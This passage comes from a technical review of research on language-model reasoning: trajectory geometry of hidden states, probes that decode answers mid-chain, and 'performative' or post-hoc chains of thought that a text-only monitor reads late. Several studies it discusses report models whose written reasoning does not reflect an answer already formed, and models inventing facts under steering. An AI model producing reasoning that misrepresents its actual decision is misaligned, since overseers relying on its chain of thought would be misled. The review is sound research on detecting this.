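Shuffling doesn't distinguish these explanations from logic. If one text now has a general rule as its third sentence and another has a bare fact there, their sentence forms, connectives and lengths no longer match. Any of these differences could make similarity at each step collapse. Zhou and colleagues ran the shuffle only on Qwen3 0.6B, and it is the paper's only baseline. They didn't test a text-only baseline or an untrained model.

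Shuffling the steps of all 80 versions of a skeleton into the same new order would be more informative. Sentence types and lengths would still match across topics and languages, but conclusions would come before their premises. If the velocities and curvatures remained similar, their similarity would depend mainly on the sentences rather than on the order of the argument. If the similarity fell sharply, that would be much better evidence that the path reflects how the steps depend on one another.

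Another test would compare valid and invalid arguments with nearly the same wording. "If A then B; A; so B" is valid, while "If A then B; B; so A" is not, although both have a conditional, a fact and a conclusion. The reverse test would keep the inference and vary its wording, replacing "if it rains, the street gets wet" with "rain makes the street wet" in some versions.

The existing results provide some evidence that the models' representations share structure across languages, since word overlap between German and Japanese can't easily explain them. A common representation of conditionals or conclusions would be an interesting finding, but recognising that a sentence is a conditional requires much less than following an argument.

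### Longer paths look less direct

When a model writes its own solutions, the lengths of the paths vary far more than in texts built from skeletons. This has a large effect on directness. Consider a random walk with $N$ steps $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$, each of length 1. The squared distance from start to end is

$$\left\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{N} \xi_t \right\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \xi_t \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{s<t} \xi_s \cdot \xi_t.$$

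The first sum is $N$, and the products in the second average out to zero. The walk therefore ends about $\sqrt{N}$ from its start after covering a distance of $N$, so its directness is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400, even though the process generating the steps hasn't changed.

The decline can be steeper. A token's hidden state depends heavily on the token itself, so successive states may behave more like independent draws from a fixed distribution than like steps in a walk. In that case, the distance between the first and last points doesn't grow with the number of steps, and directness falls roughly as $1/N$. If the path has a steady drift, directness approaches a constant as the path gets longer.

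Directness also depends on the sampling interval. A random walk over 1,000 tokens has a directness of about 0.03 if researchers record every token, but 0.10 if they record every tenth. Directness values from papers with different sampling intervals are therefore not comparable. Comparisons between prompting methods, such as the one Zhou, Zhu and colleagues made with their "speed" measure, also need to account for how many thoughts each method produces.

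### Harder problems after a correction for length

Models tend to write more when a problem is harder, so raw directness would fall with difficulty even if their computation were otherwise the same. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tried to separate the effect of length from other effects of difficulty. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics, and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true.

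They estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. Under the Rasch model they used, the probability that model $j$ solves problem $i$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 with existing measures of difficulty, such as programming contest ratings.

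For the main comparison, they matched six reasoning models, which have extra training to write long chains of thought, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Two of the reasoning models shared a baseline. Each model attempted every problem five times, and the team recorded hidden states at every tenth token in five layers. They then fitted a regression for each model and layer,

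$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $D_i$ is the average directness of the solutions to problem $i$ and $N_i$ is their average length in tokens. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the paths are more direct than the regression predicts for solutions of that length. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this residual and difficulty.

In programming, the median correlation for the reasoning models went from −0.73 before the correction to +0.41 after it. Harder problems had less direct paths overall, but more direct paths than expected for their length. The corrected medians were:

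| Domain | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a change of sign in all three domains. This overstates the mathematics result, where the median of +0.05 is close to zero and some models stayed negative. One baseline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rose only from −0.52 to −0.26. The satisfiability result does change sign, but it is almost the same for both kinds of model, so it gives little support to the idea that reasoning training changes the path. The main evidence for that idea comes from programming.

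Even there, the result depends on the form of the correction. Suppose the paths are random walks of 100, 400 and 1,600 steps, with directness values of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. The best-fitting straight line in $\log N$ predicts 0.096, 0.058 and 0.021. The longest path is slightly more direct than predicted and the middle one less direct, even though all three come from the same process.

This misfit probably doesn't explain the programming result. A correction using $N^{-1/2}$, which fits a random walk exactly, ranked the models almost the same way as the main correction, with a correlation of 0.96. But the main correction's ranking had a correlation of about 0 with the ranking from a regression of log directness on log length, and −0.62 with the ranking from comparing problems in the same length band. The paper reports that the gap between reasoning models and baselines remained under all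 four corrections, though its size varied. Comparing problems of similar length assumes the least about how directness depends on length, so its disagreement with the main correction is a reason for caution, even though each band contains fewer problems.

The team also measured how much the curvature varied along each path. In programming, after the length correction, reasoning models had less variable curvature on harder problems, with a median correlation of −0.52 between difficulty and variability. The median for baselines was about 0. The corrections agreed better on the ranking of models here, but the median for reasoning models ranged from about −0.50 to −0.02, depending on the method. Some dependence on length remained after the main correction.

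Other checks support the programming result more clearly. The positive correlation appeared in the first tenth of each solution and stayed nearly constant as the team included more text. This stability matters because the numerator of directness depends on only two hidden states, so an unusual token at the end of a solution could have a large effect. The correlation was +0.40 among correct solutions and +0.10 among incorrect ones, so the mix of correct and incorrect solutions doesn't explain all of the overall correlation.

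The two kinds of model also differ in what counts as a chain of thought. Reasoning models mark where their thinking begins and ends. For the baselines, Gjølbye and colleagues counted everything before the first block of code, which may be only a short introduction. Changing this boundary shifted the correlations by up to 0.22 for the baselines and at most 0.03 for the reasoning models. This makes the baseline figures less certain, though the gap in programming is about twice the largest shift.

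The text of the solutions suggests that a more direct path is not a sign of more focused reasoning. Three language models labelled each sentence by what it did, such as checking a result or expressing doubt. In the four reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the link between difficulty and corrected directness went together with more changes of strategy and more expressions of uncertainty. This may be because abandoning an approach takes the text further from where it started. The labels and the paths come from the same text, so the analysis can't show whether the behaviour causes the geometry. It does suggest that counts of words such as "wait" would be a useful baseline.

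The geometry reflects more than what a difficulty probe detects. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt predicted difficulty about as well in the programming baselines as in the reasoning models. In one reasoning model, Gjølbye and colleagues edited the recorded hidden states to remove the directions that a linear probe could use to predict difficulty, and the corrected correlation between difficulty and directness stayed at 0.48. They also shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction while the model was writing, but this affected the correlation no more than shifts in random directions did. The cause of the relationship is still unknown.

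### Displacement as a sign of a correct answer

In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the shape of the path to predict whether a chain of thought is correct. Their method, TRACED, combines displacement, which they call progress, with curvature, which they call stability. They report that correct chains move further and bend less than incorrect ones, which stall and change direction.

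TRACED first scales the final-layer hidden states by their effect on the model's output scores. It then uses labelled examples to find eight directions in which the steps of correct chains vary more, relative to those of incorrect chains. In these eight dimensions, with $z_t$ as the state at token $t$, the displacement score is

$$M = \frac{\lVert z_T - z_0 \rVert}{T}.$$

A simple classifier uses $M$ and the average curvature to estimate the probability that the chain is correct.

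Dividing displacement by the number of tokens $T$ corrects for length only if displacement grows in proportion to length. In a random walk with steps of length 1, the displacement is about $\sqrt{T}$, so $M$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Like directness, it halves when a chain becomes four times as long. If incorrect chains are longer on average, perhaps because they come from harder problems, $M$ will be lower for them even if the steps are no different.

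Jiang and colleagues split the problems by the number of essential reasoning steps into groups of up to 4, 5 to 8, and more than 8. On one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the classifier's AUROC was 0.775, 0.748 and 0.766 in the three groups, so it doesn't rely only on differences between simple and complex problems. But chains in the same group can differ greatly in number of tokens, so the split only partly controls for length.

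They also measured how displacement grows with the number of tokens, $T$. It grew roughly as $T^{0.82}$ for correct chains and as $T^{0.53}$ for incorrect ones, which is close to the $T^{0.5}$ of a random walk. These exponents imply that making a chain four times as long multiplies displacement by about 3.1 for correct chains and 2.1 for incorrect ones. This is better evidence for a difference in the paths than $M$ alone, because it compares displacement at the same length.

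TRACED selects directions that separate correct from incorrect chains. That could make correct chains appear to move further, although it doesn't obviously explain why their displacement grows faster with length. The classifier still works without the selected directions. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, fell only from 0.828 to 0.813 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 0.661 to 0.624 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

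The curvature score has a different weakness. TRACED doesn't use the circle through three points. With $v$ as one step and $a$ as the change from that step to the next, it computes

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 \lVert a \rVert^2 - (v \cdot a)^2}}{\lVert v \rVert^3}.$$

Doubling all the coordinates halves this curvature, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as independent of scale. If a step of length $p$ is followed by a perpendicular step of length $q$, the curvature is $q/p^2$. Two steps of length 1 give a curvature of 1, while a step of 0.5 followed by a step of 1 gives 4. A few very short steps can therefore dominate the average. They connect high curvature with "hesitation loops", in which a model moves back and forth between exploring and reflecting, but short steps could also come from repeated words or formatting.

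TRACED is competitive with simpler predictors but not far ahead of them. On DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 over six sets of questions, against 0.71 to 0.84 for a linear probe. The difference was large on GPQA (0.83 against 0.76) but tiny on GSM8K (0.806 against 0.800). On another reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the probe did better on GPQA (0.76 against 0.71). These results suggest that the shape of the path contains information about correctness, but they don't establish that it contains much beyond what a simple probe can find.

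Jiang and colleagues also added the difference between the two scores to the reward when training two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 39.7% with the ordinary reward to 44.0%, and the larger model's rose from 67.8% to 71.2%. This makes the scores look useful, whatever they measure. But a reward for high $M$ also tends to favour short solutions, so a reward that only penalised length would be an important comparison.

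### Paths through the layers

A path can also run through the layers of a model while the text stays fixed. Its first point is the model's initial representation of the prompt, and each later point is the output of the next layer. This path shows how the model processes one piece of text, not how a chain of thought develops. The two kinds of path are easy to confuse. Gjølbye and colleagues describe Zhou and colleagues' paths as running across layers, but they run across the steps of a text at the final layer.

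In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) studied these paths in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). They used 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, 30 of each of five types, including multi-step reasoning, analogies and small changes of wording such as "cat" and "a cat". For most prompts, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens at each layer.

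They measured curvature as the angle between successive movements:

$$\kappa^{(l)} = \arccos\left(\frac{v^{(l)} \cdot v^{(l+1)}}{\lVert v^{(l)} \rVert \, \lVert v^{(l+1)} \rVert}\right),$$

where $v^{(l)}$ is the change in the average state at layer $l$. Unlike Menger curvature, the angle doesn't depend directly on how far the path moves. The average was between 0.71 and 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts, or about 41 to 48 degrees, and between 0.27 and 0.31 radians for changes of wording. Analogies fell in between. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of the computation.

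They repeated the measurement on untrained models with the same architecture and random weights. The differences between types of prompt shrank to less than 0.05 radians and were no longer statistically significant. This control shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern when it processes prompts with different words and lengths. Zhou and colleagues could run the same test on their texts to see whether shared markers and sentence lengths produce similar paths in an untrained model.

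The control doesn't rule out every effect of prompt length. Every prompt passes through the same number of layers in a given model, so the $1/\sqrt{N}$ problem doesn't arise in its usual form. But the average over tokens can behave differently for short and long prompts, and the curvature measure doesn't adjust for this. Many trained models compute an unusually large hidden state for the first token, which has a weight of 1/5 in the average for a 5-token prompt and 1/15 for a 15-token prompt. An untrained model may have no such large state, so a length effect could appear only after training. For single-word concepts, the team used the last content token instead of an average, which makes the comparison with reasoning prompts less direct.

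The paper's numbers for ambiguous words also need checking. Pandey and colleagues report that the paths for a word such as "bank" separate as the model processes its two meanings, with the distance growing 5.6 times by the final layer of GPT-2. But the ratio in the figure caption for this experiment is 6.5 and is labeled as coming from "mock data". The code is public, so other researchers can recompute the result. They could also test the curvature claim using reasoning and non-reasoning prompts with the same number of tokens and the same pooling rule.

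## Reading the model's answer during the chain of thought

Researchers can train a probe to predict the model's answer and apply it while the model is still writing its chain of thought. This gives more direct evidence of where the chain of thought is heading than the shape of a path does. On easy questions, the probe often predicts the answer long before it appears in the text. This suggests that the rest of the text adds little, but the model may still be able to change its answer.

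### Building an answer probe

The researcher first collects complete chains of thought and notes the answer each one ends with. That answer becomes the label for every prefix of the chain, from the bare question to the full text. The label is the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct, so a probe that outputs 33 in the library problem has done its job if the model goes on to write 33. (Probes that predict correctness have a different target.)

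The training and test sets need to contain different questions. Prefixes of one chain share most of their text, so a probe trained on some of them could learn to identify the question and output its memorised answer. The researcher also cuts the training chains at random points, because complete chains usually state the answer near the end and a probe trained only on those might learn to detect that sentence.

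To test the probe, the researcher applies it at each point in new chains of thought and counts how often its top option matches the model's final answer. With four options, random guessing matches 25% of the time, and always picking the model's most frequent answer letter may do slightly better.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such probes for two large reasoning models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected test covering 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions. On R1's chains of thought for MMLU-Redux, a linear probe that takes one token's hidden state averaged 32% accuracy, and an attention probe reached 88%. Chance was about 28%.

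### Why an attention probe can succeed

An attention probe takes all the hidden states up to the current point and learns which ones to weight heavily. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) has a compact formula for its score:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{softmax}(A\theta_q)^\top A\theta_v$$

Each row of $A$ is the hidden state of one token at a chosen layer. Multiplying $A$ by $\theta_q$ gives one number per token, which softmax turns into a weight. Multiplying $A$ by $\theta_v$ gives another number per token, which measures how strongly that token's hidden state indicates a particular answer. The score is the weighted average of these second numbers. For four answer options, the probe needs four versions of $\theta_v$.

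Suppose one token in 50 has a state that reveals the answer and the other 49 reveal nothing. A one-token probe at a random position then reads the answer 2% of the time and guesses correctly in a quarter of the remaining cases, so it is right 26.5% of the time. Averaging all 50 states would give the useful one a weight of only 2%. But if $A\theta_q$ is 10 for the useful token and 0 for the others, that token gets a weight of $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 49)$, or 99.8%.

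Boppana and colleagues suggest that the linear probe fails because the model doesn't keep the answer in every token's state. But training may explain part of the difference between the probes. They tuned the learning rate for the attention probe and used the same value for the linear probe. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, the attention probe scored only 25.5%. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against treating a probe that fails to train as evidence that the information is absent.

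An attention probe's output also depends on all the hidden states so far, including those from the question, rather than only the latest one. If an informative token early in the chain keeps a large weight, the output can stay the same even when newer states indicate a different answer. Steady high confidence from the probe is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model hasn't changed its answer. The 88% figure is also an average over all positions, including late ones where the text may already contain the answer.

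As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained the attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out information rather than solving the questions itself. But a probe trained on random labels would do badly on new questions even if it were powerful enough to solve them, so the low score is weak evidence for their claim.

### Three predictions of the same answer

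Boppana and colleagues compared the attention probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain. In the first, forced answering, they cut the chain, closed the model's thinking section, began its answer, and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The second used a monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that received only the text. They told it to infer which option the reasoning model was leaning towards without solving the question, and to output "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

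On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were far more accurate than the monitor at the start of the chain of thought, but the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps writing as if undecided when its answer can already be predicted from its hidden states.

To put a number on this, they divided each chain into 20 equal parts and plotted the average accuracy of each method. They fitted a quadratic curve to each plot and averaged the difference between the slopes of two curves:

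| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answer vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

We can read these rates more easily by writing $P(x)$ for the probe's accuracy and $M(x)$ for the monitor's, with $x$ running from 0 at the start of the chain to 1 at the end. The average difference in slope is

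$$\int_0^1 \big(P'(x) - M'(x)\big)\,dx = \big(P(1) - M(1)\big) - \big(P(0) - M(0)\big).$$

If the probe's lead over the monitor in accuracy shrinks throughout and is close to zero at the end, the rate equals the lead at the start. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, this is about 42 percentage points.

The formula also gives a rate of zero whenever the gap stays constant, however large the gap is. A low rate therefore indicates genuine reasoning only if the gap was small to begin with. Boppana and colleagues say all three methods start near chance on GPQA-Diamond. But in their appendix, R1's probe and forced answer are both wrong in only 40% of cases at the start of the reasoning. Two predictors with 25% accuracy would both be wrong at least half the time, so at least one of them started above chance. The contrast between the two sets of questions is probably real, but the rate of 0.012 exaggerates it.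 The contrast is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA-Diamond rate is about half its MMLU-Redux rate.

The monitor's instructions also widen the gap, because they favour "N/A" in doubtful cases and "N/A" never matches the final answer. A capable model would often predict R1's answer to easy questions by solving them itself, without access to R1's hidden states. The gap therefore measures how late the text shows a commitment to an answer, and doesn't show that the hidden states contain something nobody could infer from the question.

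### What forced answering adds

Forced answering needs no training, so it can't pick up accidental patterns from labelled chains. This makes it a useful check on the GPQA-Diamond results, where Boppana and colleagues used probes trained on MMLU-Redux. The probes' lower accuracy there could simply mean that they transfer badly to new kinds of question. But forced answering shows the same slower rise in accuracy, so the model probably does need more of its reasoning on these questions.

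Forced answering gives the model a few more steps of computation, in which it may work out an answer it didn't yet have. The interruption may also make the answer worse. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the chain. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model was giving a plausible answer based on an unfinished calculation. The probe avoids these problems because it doesn't interrupt the model.

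If a probe and a forced answer agree on the same prefix, the result is less likely to be an artifact of the probe's training or of the interruption. But both methods do well on easy questions, so they will often agree because the answer is obvious. Agreement is more informative on questions where the model ends up wrong, or where separate runs end in different answers. Even then, it shows only what the model would answer at that point, and the model may change its answer later.

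### Model size, backtracking and early exit

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models trained on R1's output. Average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose with size, from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88% for R1 itself. The probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. This fits the idea that larger models can recall more answers while smaller ones need to reason. However, many probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to find the answer at all, possibly because of unstable training, so the differences in accuracy don't reflect the models alone.

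Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and appear to change course. To test whether these changes are genuine, the team picked out the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred in 2.0% of the steps in these chains and 4.5% of the steps in the others. The pattern was similar for GPT-OSS, with rates of 5.3% and 9.6%.

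In these figures, such turns are about half as common in responses where the probe is confident throughout, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's output. The timing of these turns is even less clear. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed with the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count.

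On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe had over 90% confidence in option B from the start, while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90%, but at step 38 R1's text mentioned a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A 90% reading can therefore accurately reflect the model's current leaning without predicting its final answer.

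The probe's confidence can still help save computation: one can stop the model when the probe is sufficiently confident and use the probe's prediction as the answer. The paper's headline figures are savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, gives more detail in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*. With a threshold of 95% for R1, stopping early saved 67.7% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it saved 33.4% and kept 100.8%, or about one extra correct answer among the 157 test questions. For GPT-OSS, the savings were 61.3% on MMLU-Redux and 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, with 94.9% and 98.2% of the original accuracy.

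### How soon before the end a precise answer appears

On problems that require step-by-step computation, the answer may not be decodable until the last step. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 tasks with a probe they call Tele-Lens. It transforms a single hidden state $h$ and passes the result through the model's own output matrix $L$, which normally produces the next-token probabilities:

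$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(hA)\,B\,L\big)$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The matrix $A$ compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and $B$ expands the result to the original size. The compression limits how much the probe can learn by itself. Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each target, including the final answer, the next eight tokens and the length of the chain.

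They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. In the Parity task, the model has to decide whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's average probability for the final answer was 0.51 for both models after the model had counted the second-last digit. After it had counted the last, the average was 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. Each occurrence of the digit flips the answer, so a model that only keeps a running count can't give the answer until it has finished counting.

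The Cycle task gave a similar result. The model gets a list of connections between points and must decide whether a path joins two of them. The answer became decodable only after the chain of thought had followed a complete path or cycle.

On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the probe's accuracy jumped near the beginning of the chain, which agrees with *Reasoning Theater*. A model can often recall the answer to a multiple-choice question or recognise the best option, so the probe has an answer to decode before the model writes any reasoning. On Parity, both models answered almost at random when they had to skip the chain of thought, so the probe had no early answer to find.

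Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a vague "gist" rather than the result of a plan, because the answers their probe read from the first few tokens were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. But this evidence doesn't establish their conclusion, since the lower accuracy may come from the probe, which uses one state from one layer, while a direct answer uses all of the model's layers.

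The results for the other probe targets also suggest that the models plan only a short way ahead. The probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy fell for later ones. Chain length was easy to predict on Parity, but there it depends mostly on input length. Predictions were much worse on Cycle, where chain length depends on the path between the two points.

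The early signal can also identify some questions that need no reasoning. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens, then made it answer directly if the probe was confident. The model skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions, and average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 points.

### Answers decoded before the first word

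Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer before the chain begins. They gave five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes/no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they took the hidden state at the colon. Their probe is the difference between two averages,

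$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average state for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes". The score for a new question is the cosine between its state and $w$.

The linear probe's AUROC was at least 0.988 for all five models on questions about anachronisms and social norms, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on the plausibility of statements about sports. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88. These results show that a linear probe on one token can work well if the token always comes from the same suitable position.

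The choice of label also matters. The smallest Qwen model was right on only 67% of the anachronism questions, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, a probe that detected only the correct answer would reach an AUROC of about 0.8 at most. The probe must therefore also predict many of the model's mistakes.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis and asked for the answer, in samples of 50 questions the model had answered correctly. The answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. This supports the idea that many answers don't depend on the written reasoning. But it conflicts with their explanation that probes are weak on logical deduction because the model works out those answers during the chain. Qwen2.5-3B kept its answer in all 50 logical deduction cases,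 although the probe's AUROC was only 0.69. The model may have worked out the answer after the colon, in the few steps before it had to reply, or this simple probe may have missed an answer that was already there.

When the team instead replaced the chain with one containing a deliberate mistake, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers to the anachronism questions, on which the probe was nearly perfect. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the chain but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can override them.

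Cox and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding multiples of $w$ to the hidden states while the model wrote. This flipped more answers than adding equally large vectors at right angles to $w$. Some models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, while others stated correct facts and drew the wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing facts that fit the new answer shows intact reasoning. However, of the 200 labelled chains they re-checked, 108 had originally been labelled as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

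The intervention also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier decision. In a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and adding the probe's direction had almost no more effect than adding other directions. Results from small instruction-tuned models may therefore be weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

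### A commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a chain at which the answer settles. They cut chains of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Scalena and colleagues used GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which supports the idea of a sudden change. Gemma often reached its boundary after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. They conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty. But they left out every chain where the model could answer correctly without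 reasoning, which are the cases where Boppana and colleagues' explanation predicts the earliest answers.

Every chain has a largest rise, so the definition always produces a boundary. The paper also defines $p_i$ inconsistently. The main text defines it as the model's confidence in its currently preferred answer, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main text's definition, the largest rise could lead to a temporary guess. The boundary is meaningful because, in every chain, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values after the boundary.

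To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the team changed numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept the earlier text unchanged, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they changed half the numbers, these figures fell to 27% and 72%, respectively.

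The comparison is biased towards finding the later text unimportant. When that text was altered, the model still had a correct solution up to the boundary and could still notice a mistake later, but in the other condition it had neither advantage. If changing half the later numbers alters 28% of the answers, the model clearly uses that text to some extent. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it, but caution that the steps may serve other purposes.

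Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. Boppana and colleagues similarly had difficulty matching individual turning points in the text to shifts in the probe's output. Such words may reflect how hard a question is for the model, but they are a poor guide to when its answer changes.

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so the team trained an attention probe to recognise whether the model had no answer, a temporary one or its final one. On mathematics problems, the GPT-OSS probe detected the final answer at or shortly after the right sentence in 92% of chains and too early in 6%. For Gemma, the detection rate was 62% in the main results but 95% for the best setting in an appendix. Stopping GPT-OSS at the first detection saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy, while waiting for five detections in a row saved 26%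 and kept 98%. Using the probe worked better than cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length, so the probe must pick up something specific to each chain.

### Decodable early, decided early

For arithmetic problems, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the point where the correct answer becomes available from the point, sometimes later, where it becomes stable. The answer is available at a given point if the model gives it when asked there, and stable if the model also gives it at every later point tested. R1's first answer to the Python question was available but not stable.

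An answer probe's average accuracy doesn't show whether the model has settled on an answer to some questions or is still undecided on all of them. Suppose a probe is right 62.5% of the time halfway through chains of thought on four-option questions. The model may have settled half the questions, with the probe guessing on the rest (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625). Or every question may still be open, with a 62.5% chance that the model ends on the option the probe picks. Sampling many rollouts from the same point in each chain would distinguish the two, because half the questions would give the same answer in every rollout in the first case, while answers would vary on every question in the second.

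A probe can also decode an option that the model is only considering. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) put a hint towards one option in the prompt and trained a probe to recover the hinted option at the end of the chain of thought. Accuracy was above 86% in every setting, and it remained high when the model chose a different answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* also warns that if the model is about to name an option, the probe may only be detecting the next word.

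Probes can't always read a model's answer early in its chain of thought. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that can choose not to act. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe's AUROC for predicting the decision was at most 0.68, no better than a baseline that saw only the text. By the end of the reasoning, it had risen to 0.976.

Calling an answer decided requires evidence that the remaining reasoning won't change it. Rollouts can show whether the model keeps the answer when it continues in its own words, and inserting a plausible mistake into the reasoning can show whether it keeps the answer despite the error. On Cox and colleagues' anachronism task, the model's answer could be decoded almost perfectly before the first word of reasoning, but inserted mistakes often changed it.

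## Estimating whether the reasoning will come out right

Unlike an answer probe, a correctness probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right. It could flag a bad solution for the user, or stop a model that has already solved the problem. But researchers train these probes on different labels, and a probe that predicts one label well may be of little use for predicting another.

### Three targets in one chain of thought

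The final label records whether a chain of thought ended in a correct answer, while the continuation value describes the chance of success from a given point. A researcher may also want to know at which step a failed chain became unrecoverable. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, use rollouts to define that step. If $V_t$ is the continuation value after step $t$, the best value from there to the end of the chain is

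$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \geq t} V_{t'}.$$

The point of no return is the first step at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less.

Suppose a model writes a faulty solution to the library problem, and a researcher samples 20 rollouts after each line. The counts here are invented:

| Last line so far | Correct rollouts | $V_t$ | $V_t^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (question only) | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1. 120 + 45 = 165 | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
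| 2. 165 − 30 = 145 | 2 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3. Check: 145 + 30 = 175, not 165 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4. So the library must have owned 130 novels, and 145 is right | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5. 145 ÷ 5 = 29 | 0 of 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
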